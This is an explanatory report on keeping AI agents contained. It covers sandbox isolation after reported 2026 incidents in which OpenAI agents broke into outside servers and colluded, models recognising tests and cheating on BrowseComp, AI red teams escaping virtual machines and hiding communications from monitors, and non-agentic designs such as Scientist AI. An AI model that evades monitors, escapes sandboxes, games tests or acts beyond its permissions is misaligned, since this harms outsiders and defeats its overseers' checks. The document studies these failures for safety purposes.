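
Isolation also takes time and money. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards for research had involved "great cost and delays". After the July attack, it paused runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could continue safely.

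An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI explained in September that the company couldn't simply disconnect its models because training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each change can reopen a route that somebody closed the week before. The engineer complained that nearly every post attracted five to ten comments asking for the models to be disconnected, but still thought building secure sandboxes was a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

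Both companies describe the isolation as temporary. OpenAI says it will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but Diario TI notes that the company doesn't specify what those safeguards are. Each company will largely decide for itself when its condition is met, and live access probably helps it train better agents, so each has an incentive to decide early.

### Calls for a full air gap

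Some security experts wanted stricter isolation than an offline world. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, says in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that agents will look for weaknesses in any sandbox and that a true air gap "kind of isn't optional anymore". With an air gap, the models would run on dedicated machines cut off even from the company's other systems. Accenture and the other firms in the article stand to gain from stricter standards because they sell security or testing services. Even so, they are right that a badly configured filter can't give a model a route to the internet if its machine has no outside connection.

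Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was more doubtful. He said that separating AI data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

Sidhu was discussing tests of models with powerful hacking abilities, while Adler was discussing whole data centres. A hacking test can use a fixed set of software, whereas training can last for months, with many people making changes along the way. A company could therefore put its most dangerous tests behind an air gap and use a weaker barrier for ordinary training. This would still be expensive, because the model has to run behind the air gap on chips that nobody can use for anything else during the tests. But it would offer the most protection when developers have switched off a model's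 other safeguards to see what it can do.

An air gap around the tests would not have protected anyone from the agent in OpenAI's training run on 20 September, and it would not protect people from the finished product either.

### The box opens when the model goes on sale

In the early debate about boxing, the system was meant to stay in its box for its whole working life, or at least until its makers trusted it. The new restrictions end on a commercial schedule. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI builds many of its new models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and run applications. The company therefore imitated the web so that models could learn to use it in isolation before customers connect them to the real one.

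According to Diario TI, OpenAI justifies treating research differently from sale by saying that internal models may still be going through alignment training and that researchers deliberately put them under adverse conditions. Customers get a finished model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI's repeat of the July test under customers' conditions supports this distinction.

However, isolation during training and testing can't protect anyone once the model is released. It can stop an unfinished agent from breaking into a university's server during a test, but if training has given the agent a tendency to break into servers whenever it gets stuck, the agent will still have that tendency when a customer uses it. Protection then has to come from better training, monitoring, and limits on what the customer's agent may do.

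Isolation can still help indirectly by giving developers a safer place to discover and correct such a tendency. For example, they could give a model thousands of imitation forms and train it to stop before submitting them. This makes the released model safer only if it behaves the same way with real forms.

### Why good behaviour in a test may not last

A model may behave well offline because it has no chance to misbehave. In July, OpenAI's agents found real users' login details on the internet. A stored copy of the web might contain nothing similar, so an agent that would have used those login details could pass every test.

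A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could notice that the newest page it can find is six months old, or that every hospital answers its emails within a second. If it behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, the developer will overestimate how well it behaves. Training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, so this can happen without any plan to deceive.

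BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online, and its answers are public but encrypted. Claude Opus 4.6, which had live web access, worked out in two cases that it was taking this test, then found and decrypted the answer. In one of them it also checked the decrypted answer against the original source, according to passages from Anthropic's article quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. It tried and failed to get at the test materials on sixteen other questions. These eighteen questions are about 1.4 per cent of the test. Anthropic repeated the affected questions while blocking search results that mentioned BrowseComp, and the model's score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent, PKM Wiki reports.

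The 1.4 per cent counts only cases in which the model tried to find the answers. A model can recognise a test and carry on as normal, so the true rate of recognition could be much higher. BrowseComp questions are also unusually easy to recognise as test questions, since few real users ask such contrived things. The figure therefore can't be applied to a test in which an agent does office work. An offline environment would have prevented this form of cheating, provided nobody stored the answers in it, but the questions would have looked just as artificial.

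Researchers can also have one AI model play the user and simulate the software around the model under test, then count how often the tested model shows that it recognises the test. The simulating model can go back and try a different approach when the tested model becomes suspicious, so a single test may split into several conversations, and the percentage depends on how researchers combine them. The count may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

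A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model would attack outsiders in real use. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the test, and that a dangerous one always fails unless it recognises the test, in which case it behaves perfectly and passes. If *r* is the chance that a dangerous model recognises the test, the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is 0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.9).

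| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a model is certain to recognise a test, the developer learns nothing when it passes. Repeating the test helps if the model's chance of recognising each one is independent of the others. With a 50 per cent chance each time, five passes would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But if all five tests use the same stored copy of the web and the model recognises it by the age of its pages, the developer learns almost nothing from the last four.

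Bad behaviour offline is much stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model that attacks an imitation server has shown that it can and sometimes will do this, although it might not have if it had believed the server was real.

Real use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company exposed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, which the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring each task from start to finish, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It concluded that gradual release is valuable because developers can learn from what happens. Isolation protects outsiders from unexpected failures, but it also keeps developers from finding those that appear only when the model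 does real work. Giving a few closely watched users access first is a reasonable compromise, as long as the early failures are small enough to correct.

### Containment in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI said in an October statement that it uses safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead securely. It said these cases now include large-scale red-teaming, in which the company attacks its own defences to find weaknesses.

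For this work OpenAI used teams of agents built on its best hacking models. Babcock and colleagues had suggested having a human security expert take the AI's place and try to escape, and the agents now do much the same job. Diario TI reports that the agents attacked isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, with access to its code and configuration details. They broke out of virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI says it used what they found to strengthen its defences.

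Giving the attackers the code makes this a demanding test, since an agent in training would usually know less about its surroundings. But OpenAI says only that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There may still be a route that is hard to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice an agent using. If an agent used a route that the monitors noticed, the safety of outsiders would depend on how quickly the company responded to the alert. On 20 September, the run continued for more than two hours after an alert.

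Red-teaming with AI has two further weaknesses. The next model may be better at hacking than the agents that tested its box. A misaligned agent might hide a flaw it finds. OpenAI could check for this by planting flaws and seeing whether the agents report them. Outside evaluators could provide a further check, but Diario TI reports that they have not verified all the fixes.

Even a safety case that a company writes and judges itself would improve on what happened in July. Writing a case for containment should have required someone to find out how much the agents were communicating before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. That case would not have justified selling the model, which requires separate evidence about how the model behaves when it is connected to the internet and working for customers.

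## Could powerful AI be kept non-agentic by design or by law?

An AI agent isolated during testing leaves isolation when a company sells it, so some researchers propose building non-agentic AI instead, which is designed to explain or predict without having goals about the world. The proposal developed from Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, but its supporters now have to explain why anyone would choose it when companies already sell agents. They disagree about what would keep AI non-agentic. Some rely on how engineers design and train it, and others on laws or the everyday rules of institutions such as banks and hospitals.

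### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described what AI developers produce as services that perform tasks, and objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. His "Comprehensive AI Services" are a growing collection of such systems that together could do almost anything people want done, including developing new services. On this view, agents are one kind of product, and progress doesn't depend on them.

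In the drug trial, separate services might predict toxicity, propose trial designs, translate the documents for volunteers, and book beds from a fixed list of hospitals. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A good translator may need to know a great deal about medicine and law, but its job ends when the text is finished.

The company could also have one service check another. That works only if the services don't collude, and Drexler argues that such collusion would be fragile and easy to disrupt. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another in July 2026, which shows that separation can fail. However, nearly all were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to cooperate, whereas Drexler describes diverse, specialised systems.

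Drexler offered his model partly as a forecast, and the forecast has held up less well. Companies do sell AI as many separate products, but these often run on the same general AI model. A bed-booking service built on such a model can also write exploits if asked in the right way. The service is narrow because of its scaffold and permissions, which are much easier to change than a model that only learned to book beds.

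### How a Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants a very capable general system that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system "Scientist AI" and argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, their term for the actions open to it. A chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing. A fully conscious but completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent and have strong goals, but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

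It would work roughly as follows:

1. A "world model" takes in data and generates theories about what caused them. It treats most text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as fact. If a company states that its compound is safe, the system records that the company said so, and the compound's actual safety becomes one of the things to work out.
2. The system weighs each theory by how well it predicts the data and by how short it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight.
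3. An "inference machine" receives a question and a possible answer. It estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories according to their weights.
4. The system reports the probability with the main explanations behind it, and carries no memory over to the next question.

Suppose two theories about a blood-pressure drug fit the laboratory data equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state. The second theory then gets a quarter of the weight of the first.

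| Theory | Weight | Chance of kidney damage if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The drug acts only on blood vessels | 80% | 1% |
| The drug also builds up in the kidneys | 20% | 50% |

The average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8 per cent. A system that settled on the single best theory would report 1 per cent, and the company might go ahead. Bengio and colleagues most want to avoid this kind of overconfidence.

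Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer and more accurate. But they concede that the network is never guaranteed to find every good theory. If it misses the kidney theory, for example, it will report 1 per cent with great confidence.

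### A check on other agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to keep building agents, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of its safety rules, estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them, and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

This could reduce the time that human approval takes. In the drug trial with 10,000 steps, a guardrail that caught 99 of every 100 harmful steps would cut the chance of at least one serious harm from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it also stopped one harmless step in a hundred by mistake, a doctor would have about 100 steps to review, which would take less than two hours instead of four weeks.

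Those rates apply only if the agent makes mistakes at random. An agent that is trying to get past the guardrail will look for the one harmful step in a hundred that the guardrail misses, much as OpenAI's agents spent days in July trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it watches. If so, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, would need about as much computing power as the leading companies.

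### What LawZero has shown so far

TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported LawZero's launch in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, who warned Karnofsky in 2011 that anyone could turn a tool into an agent. Bengio aimed to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

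LawZero's main public result is a mathematical argument from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely it is that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They first require that training never reward the predictor for what happens in the world because of its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data and gets credit only for explaining them. They then compare predictors that have about the same training score, and show that

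probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar scores before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If *R* is 10⁻²⁰ and *C* is a million, the probability is at most 10⁻¹⁴. If *C* is 10²⁰, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies.

The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that some finite *C* exists. The argument then depends on *C* and *R* being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They also say that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

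Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* would be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If each mistake had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. They are right not to rely on independence, because the same network produces every answer. A single false belief, for example that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause most of the 10,000 mistakes.

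The argument also does not cover misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or harm from unintentional errors. Answers that each add little risk can still add up to a large one. If each answer multiplied the odds of some disaster by 1.01, too little for the guardrail to block, a thousand answers would multiply them by about 21,000, turning a one in a million risk into about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say the builders of a real system would have to check for this separately.

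Other parts of the project were still plans in July. The step that sorts claims from facts had a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced that month that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Earlier research had trained networks to generate weighted theories, but only short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. LawZero also lists a study of whether models could detect that they are being trained from the noise developers add. That study is relevant to testing any AI, but it does not test this design.

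LawZero's first product may be a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that is the immediate goal, and a wholly new model would come later, if at all. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to make such a guardrail by adapting an existing language model. A guardrail made this way would be useful sooner, but it would start from a network trained to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

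### Legal limits on autonomy, generality and capability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which also backs LawZero, wants governments to restrict which AI systems developers can build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow what he calls tool AI, meaning systems that lack at least one of these properties. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely capable but narrow and passive, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Developers would not be allowed to combine all three properties until somebody can show how to control the result.

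He proposes several measures that support one another:

- Governments would keep account of large amounts of computing power and cap its use, at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Safer kinds of system would face lighter rules.
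- Regulators would demand more evidence of safety as a system gained more of the properties.

The caps are the easiest part to check. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching the running limit would take about 100,000 of them. Even at that speed, a training run would take 116 days to reach the training limit. That many chips and their electricity supply are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

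But computing power is only a rough stand-in for what Aguirre wants to limit. A model well below the cap can still be an agent, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was when it submitted a form against instructions. A fixed cap also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then three years from now a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and to enforce it they would have to detect training runs that use fewer and fewer chips.

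Autonomy is harder to measure than computing power. A company may describe its product as an assistant that waits for approval, while its customers turn the approval requirement off. A regulator would have to judge how people use the system as well as what the company sells.

### Permissions, audits and other ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such caps are neither necessary nor likely to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations were slow to adapt. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. However capable a system is, it can control a pharmacy only if somebody gives it access to the pharmacy's computers or it breaks in.

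They also deny that the only options are locking an AI in a box and having a person approve everything it does. Engineers already limit other software by giving each program only the permissions it needs, keeping records for auditors, and adding switches that stop a process when something looks wrong. In the drug trial, an AI could read patients' results and draft a new dose, but the hospital's software would block any change to a prescription without a doctor's signature, even if the AI were an agent in every other respect.

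Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to help, because customers don't want unreliable systems in important jobs. Self-driving cars are some evidence for this. After one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and its owner later gave up the robotaxi business. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept operating.

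The example also shows where this approach is weakest. California could correct its policy after an accident because the accident was bearable. Learning this way works for most harm that AI might do, but not for a harm so large that nobody could learn from it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such catastrophes are speculative and that governments should put resilience first. Stronger computer security and public health, for example, would help whatever the cause of an attack.

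### When a user adds the agent loop

Scientist AI is as easy to wrap in a loop that carries out its suggestions as earlier language models were, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. They propose that the system's own guardrail refuse dangerous questions, but say that technical measures alone can't solve the problem. A guardrail may work well on a company's own servers, but it is separate from the predictor, so anyone with a private copy of the weights can leave it out.

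A loop around an honest predictor would still be safer than one around a model with hidden goals, because a well-meaning user could ask about side effects and get a truthful answer. But as Bostrom warned, a search for the best plan could turn up one that does harm in a way the user never asks about. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of an agent, even without any reward.

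Drexler likewise accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. Under Aguirre's rules, whoever adds the loop may create a system with all three properties and become liable for what it does. That liability should deter a large company, but it would do much less to deter a hobbyist who couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe or a terrorist who has no intention of paying them.

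Narayanan and Kapoor have the most practical answer, because the defences they propose work no matter who built the agent. A bank can refuse a suspicious transfer from any program. But this approach protects only well-defended systems, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without being given access.

### Goals that arise in training

Even if nobody adds an agent loop, training might produce a system with goals. For example, a predictor rewarded for long-run accuracy could learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by fixing the data before training starts, so changing the world can't improve the training score. They also suggest asking questions about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer, an approach similar to Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle.

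They also argue that a hidden goal would take extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. That applies to the theories the system generates, but less clearly to the neural network doing the calculations, which could pick up unwanted habits of its own. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 work that a network might encode beliefs it can't put into words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model knows. Still, removing rewards for real-world results should remove one strong source of goals. OpenAI's agents learned to look for ways round obstacles partly because training rewarded them for it.

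Drexler argues that training by trial and error need not produce an agent that seeks rewards, though he also calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. Aguirre's caps limit how capable a badly trained system can become. They don't require anyone to know the system's goals, which is an advantage while nobody can read them reliably.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover bad behaviour in minor jobs before they trust a system with major ones. An incident in July 2026 counts against relying on that. OpenAI's research model attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing it and had not yet trusted it with any job outside OpenAI.

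### What people would give up without agents

Bengio calls the supposed need for agents a false choice, TIME reports, and for scientific research he has a good argument. Gwern argued for agents partly because they can choose their own experiments, but a predictor can help choose them too. Bengio and colleagues propose that it estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. In the search for the concentration that kills cells, the predictor could recommend each test for a technician to carry out, and it wouldn't need to want a particular result to do so.

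The argument is weaker for work that consists of taking actions, such as running a website overnight or replying to thousands of customers. For that work, Scientist AI would have to supervise an agent and could not replace it. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories still bet on agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs.

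Drexler claimed that general agents would offer no compelling value, because a collection of services could do the same work. Buyers seem to disagree, at least in programming, where they like handing over a whole job without dividing it up. His claim that there would be little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI has held up better. Company boards still choose what to build and whom to hire, even when agents write most of the code.

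Aguirre accepts that his limits would have downsides but argues that tool AI could provide most of the benefits people want, including new medicines. Nobody can yet check whether it could provide most of them, because nobody has measured the benefits of the systems he would forbid.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people who have good software, at least at forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, two tasks that would give it power over others. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised far more than professional canvassers did. That doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because the sums were pennies and the cause was a good one, but it makes the prediction seem less likely to hold.

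### Firms and states that refuse

A government or company may want agents whatever the others do. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the only solution to a race to build them is global coordination. They hoped that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make agreement easier, since countries would be giving up less. They also thought that treaties could not remove the risk entirely, and that people might eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one. One intended use of Scientist AI, the non-agentic system they proposed, is to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

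Since asking for a new design, Bengio has also called on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Aguirre responds to the worry about defection by arguing that racing makes no sense even for a selfish country. If nobody can control a system with all three properties, the country that builds it first hands power to the machine instead of gaining it. This argument should persuade a government that believes the premise, but one that thinks its own engineers can keep control has a reason to race and to keep the project secret. Aguirre therefore wants chips that can report or limit their own use, and an agreement that begins with the United States and China. That agreement could cover most of the world's advanced chips if both governments let inspectors in.

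Drexler expected that if dangerous agents appeared, the world would already have superhuman AI services to defend itself. Those services would help a great deal against a single developer who defected late and built an agent. They would help less if the leading companies were building agents, because the defenders would then have no head start.

Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to stop AI from spreading will fail, and prefer rules for each industry. A hospital regulator can forbid AI from prescribing drugs without supervision in its own country, whatever happens abroad. But the regulator can't stop a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous system, so these rules work better against ordinary harms than against a catastrophe that crosses borders.

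### Which claims need engineers and which need inspectors

Whether a training method produces goals is a technical question that the law doesn't affect. Even if a predictor is proven to have no goals, someone could still turn it into an agent by running it in a loop that acts on its outputs, and preventing that depends on enforcement. Different evidence is therefore needed to test the claim that a training method avoids producing goals and the claim that a law can stop people from adding such a loop.

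| Claim | Depends on | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fixed data doesn't produce goals | Engineering | Separately trained predictors whose errors repeatedly favour one outcome |
| A non-agentic system can match agents in research | Engineering | Agents making better discoveries with the same computing power and laboratory time |
| A guardrail can supervise an equally capable agent | Engineering | Agents that learn to get harmful actions approved |
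| Computing caps keep dangerous systems from being built | Both | A dangerous agent trained below the cap, or a large hidden data centre |
| Users will leave guardrails switched on | Enforcement | Many copies running without them |
| Institutions will withhold access until an AI has earned it | Enforcement | Companies granting broad access before testing |

To look for the first kind of evidence, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping those with similar scores, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

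An experiment could also separate the two kinds of failure in one system. Researchers would put a trained predictor in a loop inside a simulated hospital and give the system a goal it could reach faster by hiding a side effect from the doctors. They would then ask the same predictor, outside the loop, how likely the side effect was. If the predictor gave an accurate probability and the loop still hid the side effect, the engineering would have worked, and preventing the harm would require controlling who may build such loops. If the predictor understated the risk whenever an accurate answer would block the plan, the design would have failed, and inspectors could not fix it by checking permissions.
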